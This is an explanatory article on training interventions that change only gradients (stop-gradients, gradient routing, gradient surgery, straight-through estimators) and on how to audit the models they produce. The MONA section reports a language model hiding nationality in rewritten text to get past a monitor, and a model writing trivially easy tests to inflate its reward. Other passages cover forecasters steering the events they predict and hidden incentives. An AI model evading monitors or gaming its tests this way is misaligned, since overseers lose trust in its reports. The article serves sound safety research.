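# Training interventions that act only on gradients, and how to audit the models they produce

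## What is a gradient-only training intervention?

A gradient-only training intervention changes how a neural network learns from an example without changing what the network computes on that example. The network reads the same input, produces the same output and gets the same score, but the resulting adjustment to its weights is different. Machine-learning engineers routinely use such interventions, for instance to save memory or to train networks containing operations that lack useful derivatives. AI safety researchers use them, for example, to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that they can later delete, or to keep a model's refusals intact while a customer fine-tunes it (trains it further on the customer's own data). A closely related technique is the training-only component, an extra part that developers attach to the network during training and remove before anyone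 uses the model.

### How a network learns from one example

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the network turns an input into an output and a loss function compares that output with the desired one. The result is the loss, a single number that is higher when the output is worse. In the backward pass, software calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. These sensitivities make up the gradient. An optimiser then nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with new data.

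The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus, by which sensitivities multiply along a chain of operations. Suppose a network multiplies its input by its only parameter, w = 3. The input is 2, so the output is 6. If the desired output is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 1. The loss changes by 2 per unit of output and the output changes by 2 per unit of w, so the loss changes by 2 × 2 = 4 per unit of w. An optimiser with a learning rate (step size) of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 from w, which lowers the next output to 5.2 and the loss to 0.04.

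Software handles the two passes separately. In PyTorch, a standard programming library for this work, the forward pass computes each value and records the rule for passing gradients back through each operation (PyTorch, *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd*, 2017). The backward pass then follows that record from the loss to the parameters. A programmer can therefore edit the record without changing the values.

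### The stop-gradient

The simplest such edit is the stop-gradient (`detach` in PyTorch), an operation that passes a value forward unchanged and sends no gradient back through it. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines it by setting sg(f) equal to f and the derivative of sg(f) to zero. The update therefore treats f as a constant, even if f depends on the parameters.

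At w = 3, the function y = w × sg(w) outputs 9, the same as w squared. The derivative of w squared is 6, because each of the two factors contributes 3. The stop-gradient removes the second factor's contribution, which leaves 3. The documentation for the JAX library covers the cases where nothing is stopped and where everything is stopped. The table below adds the result of one optimiser step meant to lower y, with a learning rate of 0.1.

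| Function | Output at w = 3 | Derivative | w after one step | Output at the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w × w | 9 | 6 | 2.4 | 5.76 |
| w × sg(w) | 9 | 3 | 2.7 | 7.29 |
| sg(w) × sg(w) | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Nobody looking at the first column of numbers could tell the three functions apart. The last column separates them at once.

In this toy case, the half-stopped version only learns more slowly. Larger models can be affected more seriously because the update that a stop-gradient produces need not be the gradient of any loss, as Shen and colleagues point out. Other stop-gradients have no effect on what the model learns. For example, JAX's code for the softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, first subtracts the largest score from all of them and wraps that largest score in a stop-gradient for efficiency. Subtracting the same number from every score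 doesn't change the probabilities, so no net gradient would have flowed through that path anyway. A stop-gradient in training code is therefore not enough to show that the model learned anything different.

### Which methods qualify

An engineer can test whether an intervention is gradient-only by running one training step twice, once with the intervention and once without it, using the same starting parameters, data and random numbers. The intervention is gradient-only if every value in the forward pass, including the loss, is the same in both runs and only the update differs.

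*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives an example, a method that predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of several smaller predictions and applies a stop-gradient, sg, to the weights w. Because sg(w) has the same value as w, the stop-gradient does not change the prediction for any input, the loss, or the parameter settings that minimise the loss. It does change the path that training takes, and the paper acknowledges that its theorems about the best possible solution do not show that training with the stop-gradient reaches that solution.

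Stop-gradients pass the test by construction, but a coding mistake can still alter the forward pass. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, the detached tensor shares memory with the original, so code that overwrites one also overwrites the other.

Gradient routing is also a gradient-only intervention. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) masks gradients by data point, so that chosen data update only chosen parts of the network. In the paper's sample code, each layer's output is replaced by a weighted sum of itself and a detached copy of itself. The weights add up to one, so the output's value doesn't change. Gradient surgery, the third family, acts later, after the gradients have been computed. When a developer trains one network on several objectives, each objective has its own gradient, and sometimes two of these point in opposing directions. *Gradient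 Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) removes from each gradient the component that conflicts with the other, then passes the result to the optimiser. The forward pass is already over by then, so the edit cannot change it.

Read literally, the test also covers ordinary techniques such as freezing a layer (telling the software not to update it) or lowering the learning rate. No sharp line separates these from the interventions that interest safety researchers, but the latter are selective: they let the learning signal from some data or some objectives through to some parameters and hold back the rest. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues implemented routing as a reduced, possibly negative, learning rate for particular words in particular groups of neurons.

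The straight-through estimator is harder to classify, because whether it counts as gradient-only depends on what it is compared with. Some networks contain a hard switch that outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. Its true derivative is zero almost everywhere, so no learning signal passes back through it. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes a fix, which it credits to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass runs the switch unchanged, and the backward pass treats the switch as if it had copied its input, which replaces the true derivative with 1. The estimator counts as gradient-only when compared with the same switch using its true derivative, because only the update differs. If the comparison is a network with a smooth function in place of the switch, the forward values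 differ too. The first comparison is more useful because it isolates the effect of replacing the derivative.

Auxiliary heads fail the strict test because they add computations and a loss term to the forward pass. A head is an extra output layer that reads the network's internal activations, the intermediate values of the forward pass. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attaches two heads to a language model that reasons before it answers. Each is a single linear layer that predicts from the activations whether the user's request is safe, and its errors add to the loss. The heads' outputs don't feed back into the model, so its next-word predictions at that step are the same as they would be without the heads. The heads affect the finished model only through the gradients they send into the layers below, and the developers discard them after training.

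Training-time steering vectors are less similar to gradient-only interventions. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that adds a fixed vector to the activations of one layer during fine-tuning. The vector pushes the model towards an unwanted trait, such as an "evil" persona, and developers remove it afterwards. While in place, it changes every value downstream of that layer, including the model's predictions, so the method intervenes in the forward pass. It is still related to gradient-only interventions because users never receive the vector and because it reverses part of the training signal. Grant and colleagues found that gradients which would have strengthened the trait weaken it instead.

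Published methods often combine several components, and the test applies to each one separately. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient surgery to protect a model's safety training while a customer fine-tunes it. The surgery edits only the update, but the method also adds 100 trusted safety examples and an extra loss that keeps the model's answers to harmful prompts close to the original model's. If the finished model is safer, those additions may be part of the reason.

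These ingredients distinguish gradient-only interventions from more familiar methods, such as changing the training data. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with data filtering in a small model trained on children's stories, aiming for a model that could not handle stories about forests and trees. Filtering removes the labelled stories from training, whereas under routing the model still predicts them and incurs a loss on them, but the method controls which neurons are updated as a result. Inoculation prompting, which Grant and colleagues compare with their steering vector, also changes the data, because developers begin the training examples with an instruction that invites the unwanted trait.

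Changing the loss also differs from a gradient-only intervention. Adding a penalty for an undesired property changes the quantity that training minimizes, and anyone who logs the loss can see the change. Output filtering happens when people use the model and involves no learning. A filter that blocks dangerous answers doesn't change the weights, so someone who obtains the weights can run them without it.

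### Invisible at one step, visible later

A gradient-only intervention does not change the model's output within a single training step, but it does change the parameters after that step. Over thousands of steps, these changes can build up into a model that behaves quite differently from one produced by ordinary training. Gradient surgery shows this most clearly because it adds no new data and no new loss. On sets of simulated robot tasks, Yu and colleagues report an absolute improvement of more than 30% over earlier approaches. The steering vector also changes the trained model. After fine-tuning on strongly "evil" text, the undefended model scored 91.7 out of 100 for that trait, while a model trained with the vector scored 33.3 once the vector was removed.

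The finished models can therefore differ in behaviour, but a given test may not reveal the difference. Behavioural evaluation means testing a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, defines such a test as a finite procedure that interacts with the model by a fixed protocol and bases its result "solely on observable behavior". This definition covers benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Two models are behaviourally equivalent under a test if they produce the same distribution of results on it. At the step where a gradient-only intervention acts, the models with and without it are equivalent under every possible test, because their parameters are still identical. From the next step on, that guarantee no longer holds, and a test will distinguish the models only if they behave differently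 on its inputs. This matters in practice because, according to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), most current and proposed audits of language models use only inputs and outputs.

An auditor also has to know which version of the model to test. The deployed configuration is the exact set of weights and modules that users receive, and with the methods above it often differs from the one used in training. If training used an auxiliary head or a steering vector, the deployed configuration is the model without it. Gradient routing can yield two candidates from one training run, the complete network and a trimmed network without the region that holds the unwanted knowledge. An auditor can learn little about the trimmed network by testing the complete one. Cloud and colleagues briefly fine-tune the trimmed network to repair the damage that the deletion causes.

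*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, says that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. A gradient-only intervention deliberately changes how a model learns. This leaves open what each method changes in the finished model and how someone with access to the weights or to the training run can detect the change.

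## What does training optimise when a stop-gradient blocks part of the loss?

Ordinary training moves the parameters downhill on the loss, but when a stop-gradient blocks part of that loss, the updates often do not follow the gradient of any function. This matters for safety because a developer may use a stop-gradient to keep a model from learning to reduce its loss in unwanted ways, such as by influencing the events it is supposed to predict. Whether this works depends on where the remaining updates take the parameters and on what other processes select the finished model.

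### Updates that follow no loss function

The best-studied case comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images or video. The developer takes two views of the same image, such as two crops. An encoder turns each view into a list of numbers, and a small predictor network is trained to predict the second list from the first. The loss is the distance between the prediction and the target. The encoder can bring this loss to zero without learning anything if it outputs the same numbers for every image, because the prediction is then always right. This failure is known as collapse.

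SimSiam (2021) puts a stop-gradient on the target, so the update improves the prediction and treats the target as fixed. BYOL (2020) takes its target from a slowly moving average of past encoders. Both work well in practice. BYOL's developers conjectured that no loss function describes their method, and Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. They showed that neither procedure, in general, minimises the loss from which it was derived, and that if it converges, it doesn't, in general, converge to a collapsed solution (Proposition 3.1). They also showed that, for a squared-distance loss and smooth networks with a linear last layer, the updates are not, in general, the gradient of any smooth function (Proposition 3.2). Here, "in general" means that exceptions exist for special data, but an arbitrarily small change to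 the data can remove them.

The proof of Proposition 3.2 uses a test from calculus. Suppose a method has two parameters, θ and ψ, and each update subtracts a multiple of P from θ and of Q from ψ. If P and Q are the partial derivatives of one smooth function with respect to θ and ψ, then P must change with ψ at the same rate as Q changes with θ, because both rates equal that function's mixed second derivative. If the rates differ, no smooth function has P and Q as its partial derivatives.

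A one-number version of the problem shows the test failing. Let the encoder multiply its input by θ, let the predictor multiply the result by ψ, and let both views equal 1. With a stop-gradient (sg) on the target, the loss is ½(ψθ − sg(θ))². Differentiating with the second θ held constant gives

P = ψ(ψ − 1)θ and Q = θ²(ψ − 1).

P changes with ψ at the rate (2ψ − 1)θ, and Q changes with θ at the rate (2ψ − 2)θ. These rates differ by θ, so the updates are not the gradient of any function.

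If the slopes came from a single function of θ and ψ, they would add up to zero around any closed loop. On the rectangle in which θ runs from 1 to 2 and ψ from 0 to 1, the side at θ = 2 contributes −2, the return at θ = 1 contributes +0.5, and the other two sides contribute nothing. The total is −1.5, so no function of θ and ψ has these slopes.

The effect of a stop-gradient can be as large as a change of sign. The table compares ordinary training with training with the stop-gradient, both starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0.5. The last two rows assume very small steps.

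| | Ordinary gradient | With the stop-gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope for θ | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Slope for ψ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| End point | θ ≈ 0.87, ψ = 1 | θ ≈ 1.32, ψ = 1 |
| End point with a small penalty on large weights, 0.05(θ² + ψ²) | θ = 0 (collapse) | θ = ψ ≈ 0.89 |

Ordinary training shrinks θ, because moving the target towards the prediction is one way to lower the loss. The stop-gradient blocks the gradient through the target, and θ grows. Without the penalty, both versions reach a loss of exactly zero, so an auditor could not tell from the final loss which one the developer had used.

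Ponce and colleagues proved that minimising the original loss always leads to collapse, as in the last row, when the encoder and predictor are linear and the loss includes such a penalty. The equilibria of the stop-gradient version are generally stable, but training may not reach a useful one. In 10,000 random simulations with one-dimensional inputs, the stop-gradient method avoided collapse 82.0% of the time and the moving-average method 92.8%. Ponce and colleagues also trained video models for 300,000 steps. The original loss was lowest early on and the parameters never settled, yet the models' accuracy at classifying actions rose at first. Later it fell for the stop-gradient method and levelled off for the moving-average method.

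Each update follows the slope of an ordinary loss whose target is frozen at its current value, but that loss changes at every step. The theorem therefore does not imply that training has no direction.

Temporal-difference learning is an older example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Each update moves an estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation, and treats that sum as a constant. Suppose situation A yields reward r and leads to B, which yields reward s and ends the episode. With estimates a and b, the slopes are a − r − b and b − s. A's slope changes with b at the rate −1, but B's slope doesn't depend on a, so this method fails the cross-derivative test too. The estimates still converge to the correct values, b = s and a = r + s. But because the slopes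 aren't the gradient of any loss, one has to work out where training ends up from the updates themselves.

### Forecasts that change the event

In forecasting, training with a stop-gradient can end at a better solution than the minimum of the full loss. A published forecast can alter the event it describes, as when a newspaper's prediction of a bank run makes customers withdraw their money. Forecasters are often scored with a proper scoring rule, under which honestly reporting one's beliefs earns the best expected score. That property assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and a 1956 paper by McCarthy stated it explicitly.

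Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped the assumption that a prediction cannot influence the event it predicts. They call a report a fixed point if it equals the event's probability after the report is made. A report is a performative optimum if no other report has a better expected score when each report's influence on the event is taken into account.

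Suppose the event has probability 0.2 + 0.5p once the forecaster has reported p, and the forecaster's loss is its squared error. The expected loss is the squared gap between the report and the event's probability, plus the variance of the outcome, which is that probability times one minus itself.

| Report p | Resulting probability | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Expected error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
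| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The expected error is 0.2 + 0.1p, so full optimisation produces a report of p = 0. This report is wrong, since the event then happens a fifth of the time, but its expected error is 0.2, compared with 0.24 for the accurate report of p = 0.4. Reporting 0 makes the event easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

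A different scoring rule mostly doesn't help. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report earns the best score), there are cases like this one, where the only fixed point is not the optimum. When a prediction has limited influence on a yes-or-no event, they can design a rule that brings the optimal report arbitrarily close to accurate, but the stakes then vary enormously across the probability range. With three or more outcomes, no rule achieves this. In 948 random simulations with five outcomes, the optimal report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists.

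*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) studies a forecaster trained to adjust its report with a stop-gradient, which treats the event's probability as a constant. In the example, the slope of the loss becomes p − 0.4, which is twice the gap between the report p and the probability. Training therefore raises any report below 0.4, lowers any report above it, and settles at the accurate forecast. More generally, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the fixed points are exactly the reports that remain optimal when the resulting probability is held constant.

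A developer can get this effect without writing a stop-gradient. If training scores each forecast after the outcome is known and then updates the model on that score, the outcome enters the calculation as fixed data, and no gradient flows back through the model's influence on it. But the result depends on the algorithm. Treutlein and Hudson point out that policy gradients, which try out reports and reinforce those that score well, lead back to the performative optimum. So does learning an expected score for each possible report and choosing the report with the highest. Both methods account for a report's influence on the outcome without differentiating through it, because they use the score each report receives after it has had that influence.

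Their main caveat is that an accurate forecast may still be a bad one to publish. Where several fixed points exist, the starting point and the details of the procedure determine which one training reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for the bank run with fixed points at probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Small stopped updates that start at 0.5 move the forecast down to 0.1, and the bank probably survives, but if they start at 0.7, the forecast rises to 0.9 and the bank probably fails. Both final forecasts are accurate. Full optimisation does worse here, because announcing a certain bank run gives the lowest expected squared error, and the run then happens with probability of about 0.95. Training with a stopped gradient doesn't search for the most predictable future, but Treutlein and Hudson still consider forecasters that only predict things they cannot influence the safest.

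### Hidden incentives and outer loops

The forecaster with the stop-gradient would still lower its error by reporting 0. The stop-gradient only keeps this effect out of the gradient updates. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as present if the behaviour would improve measured performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour at above-chance levels, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. By these definitions, the incentive is still present when a stop-gradient is used, but it is hidden.

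Krueger and colleagues built two small "unit tests" in which a learner can gain by changing its own future data. In both, the update ignores effects on later steps, which is equivalent to using a stop-gradient, though neither test uses one explicitly.

In the supervised test, a model guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But whenever it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other is not random at the next step, which reduces future losses. The model fails the test to the extent that it guesses above 0.5.

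The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. The algorithm counts only the current reward, so the agent should defect. Defecting counts as a pass because the test checks whether the agent has a reason to alter its own future data, and an agent that optimises only its current reward has none.

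Plain learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning rates. It trains many copies in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The loss, the rewards and the inner updates stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed both tests. Short intervals between overwrites also made failure more likely.

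The outer loop's longer time horizon may explain some of the failures but not all of them, because they occurred even when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperators tend to be receiving the reward for it. Results from Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, offer some support. With no outer loop, Q-learning failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs. These failures required a contrived start, with one artificial memory of defecting and a first state set by hand. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect.

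One remedy tested was context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This reduced unit-test failures to near the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached about 20% in one setting with ten learners and the shortest interval. It also stopped the Q-learning failures.

In a simulated news recommender, context swapping had no significant effect on the extra drift in users' interests that population-based training caused. Simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, and visit more often when they are satisfied. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so testing only a weak model could have been falsely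 reassuring. Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the copies of the environment become different from one another, so the best behaviour in one is no longer the best in another.

### Taking the incentive out of the score

If an outer loop can find whatever the inner updates ignore, a more robust approach is to change the score that both use. Research on this relies on causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that mark an agent's decisions and its utility (the quantity it maximises) and use arrows to show causal effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find incentives by following the arrows, and applies the method to a question-answering system that can influence the world through its answers. In the version of the method relevant here, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable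 only if a path runs from its action through that variable to its utility, and a stop-gradient does not remove any of the arrows.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes cutting the path in the objective itself. The paper calls parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. To score an action, the designer picks a default action, works out how the delicate part would have developed under that default, and calculates the reward as if it had developed that way. The agent then gains nothing by influencing the delicate part.

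In their simplest example, an agent fetches an ice cream. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The path-specific agent takes the long path, because it is scored as if the person were still on the short one. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path, because it responds to the delicate variable without using it as a means.

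In the forecasting example, with a default report of 0, the method fixes the event's probability at 0.2 when scoring reports, so the best report becomes 0.2. No optimiser of that score, inner or outer, can improve it by influencing the event. But once the forecaster publishes 0.2, the real probability is 0.3, so the method loses the accuracy that the stop-gradient delivered.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the same news recommender, applying it to the score that population-based training uses for selection. Users' preferences drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They also explain that context swapping had failed because learners return to the same environment after a fixed number of steps, which weakens the incentive without removing it, and because the environments diverge in the meantime. Some drift remained under every method, and even a recommender that chose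 articles at random caused some. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it rarely harms it. The method also requires the designer to estimate what would have happened under the default. Beyond a single time step, the designer cannot get that estimate from experiments alone and needs a simulator or further assumptions.

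### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper from Google DeepMind, applies similar ideas to language models. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes an early action that sets up a high reward later, in a way its designers would reject. The method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its own immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, so rewards from later steps do not affect that action's training. According to a theorem in the paper, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by misleading the overseer.

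Their experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash are close to a pure test of blocking a path, because the MONA agent and the ordinary one received the same rewards and differed only in which steps each reward trained. In one task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, which got past the monitor and informed the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality, that model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change.

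MONA's protection disappeared in a variant that based approval on actual outcomes. A frozen copy of the model finished the task using the rewritten application, and the score of its decision became the approval for the rewrite. The hidden signals returned because this reward contained the information that the short horizon was meant to block. If an overseer plays every episode to the end and returns the final reward as approval, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise.

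In practice, approval will probably come from a trained model, and there is still little evidence on how well that works. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used another of the MONA environments, a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera to collect its reward twice. In the published reference runs, agents hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA with perfect approval, they never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath's best run with learned approval also showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. These pilot runs used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million originally, so they mostly show an agent that had not yet learned the task and are weak evidence about whether a competent agent would hack.

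### What selection can bring back

A stop-gradient guarantees only that the blocked path contributes no term to each parameter update. The gradient therefore never reinforces a behaviour because of its effects along that path, but the behaviour can still appear as a side effect or because the model learned it elsewhere. Any procedure that compares whole models by their measured results also takes the blocked path's effects fully into account.

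Suppose the forecaster's report starts at 0 and its learning rate is 0.1. After ten stop-gradient updates it reports 0.26, with an expected error of 0.226. After a hundred it reports 0.40, with an expected error of 0.24. Every update made the forecast more accurate but raised the measured error. A developer who saves several versions and keeps the one with the lowest live error will therefore keep the untrained one, which reports 0. Choosing among learning rates or random seeds by live error has the same bias. Scoring the versions on past events, which no forecast could have influenced, removes the bias.

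How much of a blocked incentive returns depends on how strongly the developer selects among models. Krueger and colleagues saw more failures with larger populations and more frequent comparisons. An occasional choice between two or three models exerts far less pressure, but even a single choice can matter when the models' measured rewards differ widely. In one MONA experiment, the model wrote its own tests and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it wrote trivially easy tests and earned a higher measured reward. With MONA, it wrote better code, as judged by tests it had not written. A team choosing between the two models by measured reward would have released the one that hacked its reward.

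## What happens when the backward pass uses a different function from the forward pass?

If the backward pass differentiates a function that the network did not run, training updates the network as if it had run that function, which may not improve the network that users receive. Developers accept this risk because some useful operations have no informative derivative. The usual substitute is the straight-through estimator. Interpretability researchers now use it widely to train networks that make hard on-off decisions, because these networks are easier to interpret.

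### The straight-through rule

A hard switch, or threshold, blocks the learning signal because a tiny change in its input almost never changes its output. The straight-through rule, which Bengio and colleagues tested in 2013, gets past this by pretending that the slope is 1. In code, a programmer can write the output as

soft + sg(hard − soft),

where "hard" is the thresholded value, "soft" is a smooth stand-in and sg is the stop-gradient. In the forward pass the two soft terms cancel and leave the hard value. In the backward pass the bracket counts as a constant, so only the slope of the soft term remains. Vilar and Saiz (2026), in *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization*, use this formula to fit simulations of chemical reactions, where each reaction either happens or doesn't. They keep the hard events in the forward pass because parameters fitted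 to a smoothed simulation may not work in the exact one.

Suppose a unit has an input of 0.2 and therefore outputs 1, but the target is 0, so the squared error is 1. With the input itself as the soft term, the formula gives 0.2 + sg(1 − 0.2) = 1, which matches the unit's output. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2, and the straight-through rule uses the same value as the gradient for the input. With a step size of 0.5, the update subtracts 1 from the input, which becomes −0.8, so the unit outputs 0 and the loss falls to 0. With the true derivative, which is zero, the input would have stayed at 0.2 and the loss at 1.

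The rule also worked in a small network that Bengio and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits. Gates switched on about 10% of the network's 2,000 hidden units for each image. Straight-through gates gave a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven methods compared.

### A unit that learns the wrong answer

Bengio and colleagues called the estimator "clearly" biased but added that it has the right sign for a single layer of neurons. The sign can be wrong even for a single unit, so updates are not guaranteed to point downhill on average.

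Suppose the unit outputs h = 1 with probability p and h = 0 otherwise, and the loss is (h − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 when the unit fires and 0.2025 when it doesn't, so the expected loss is 0.2025 + 0.1p. Its slope is 0.1 for every p, so the expected loss is lowest when the unit never fires.

The straight-through rule uses the slope of the loss at the sampled output, 2(h − 0.45). This is 1.1 when the unit fires and −0.9 when it doesn't. The average is 1.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = 2p − 0.9.

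| Probability of firing | Expected loss | True slope | Average straight-through slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2125 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.45 | 0.2475 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2825 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Below p = 0.45 the estimator has the wrong sign. A unit that starts at p = 0.1 therefore fires more and more often, which raises its expected loss. It settles around p = 0.45, with an expected loss of 0.2475 instead of 0.2025.

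The estimator follows the gradient of a different loss. Its slope, 2p − 0.9, is exactly the derivative of (p − 0.45)², the loss of a unit that could output the fraction p itself, for which 0.45 would be perfect. The real unit can only output 0 or 1, and the substitute loss omits p(1 − p), the expected loss that this randomness adds. The 2013 remark does hold if the loss only rises or only falls between the two outputs. That was true in the first example, where the target was 0, but it is not true when the target lies between the two outputs.

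The problem comes from *REBAR* (2017), which used it to test a related estimator, the Concrete (or Gumbel-Softmax) relaxation. This estimator replaces the hard choice with a smooth one whose sharpness depends on a "temperature". It too settled on a random answer, while unbiased methods found the right one. Lowering the temperature fixed this in this simple case, but Vilar and Saiz note that low temperatures make gradients noisier.

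According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), some authors use "straight-through" for any rule that replaces the threshold's derivative with a constant, and others use it for an estimator derived from a probabilistic model of units that fire at random. So a developer who says a model "used straight-through" hasn't specified which slope the backward pass used.

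### When the bias is small, and when it helps

*MuProp* (2015) used an unbiased estimator that significantly outperformed straight-through on some tasks. However, unbiased estimators are noisy, which becomes a problem in deep networks. In *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020), Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach accept some bias to reduce the noise. They derive the straight-through rule from the exact gradient of a network whose units fire at random, using a series of linear approximations. One of these approximations is reasonable when many units feed the next layer, so that flipping any one of them changes little. That condition doesn't hold for the unit in the example, because flipping it changes everything.

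Most recent theory concerns quantisation, the rounding of a model's weights to a few allowed values to save memory. Rounding can also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. In quantisation-aware training, the forward pass uses the rounded weights while the optimiser updates a full-precision copy. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes straight-through as the most widely used way to get gradients past the rounding. *Q-MINO* (2026) considers the resulting mismatch between the forward and backward passes a structural flaw that is especially bad when weights have only 4 or 2 bits.

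*Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (Li, Ma and Cui, 2026) argues that the mismatch can be useful. In a one-weight version of the argument, the loss is zero for weights between −0.7 and 0.7 and 5(|w| − 0.7)² outside that range, and users will receive w rounded to a whole number. A full-precision weight of 0.6 has zero loss and zero slope, so ordinary training doesn't change it, but it rounds to 1, where the loss is 0.45. Straight-through training computes a slope of 3 at the rounded weight and uses it to update the full-precision weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 0.6 to 0.3, which rounds to 0, where the loss is zero.

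Li and colleagues prove that this kind of recovery takes finitely many steps, given assumptions about the shape of the loss and the rounding near the trained model. Their experiments on vision and language models are consistent with the proof, but their plots of the loss along selected directions can't confirm every assumption. Their results don't contradict *Q-MINO*, because training with a biased gradient taken at the deployed weights can work better than rounding a finished model and still work worse than training with a better gradient.

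Other proofs cover narrower cases. For 1-bit weights, *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) shows that, after an initial period, a weight with the wrong sign returns to the right one after a single step, and bounds how often such errors occur. The bound applies to an average over training, so a model saved at a given step may still contain wrong signs. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) points out that earlier analyses assumed access to the whole data distribution. Little work has examined how well straight-through training on a finite dataset carries over to new data.

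### JumpReLU sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research has a more careful version of the rule. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can recognise what each feature stands for. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives each feature its own threshold. Its activation function, JumpReLU, leaves a feature's score unchanged if it is above the threshold and sets it to zero if it is below. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features.

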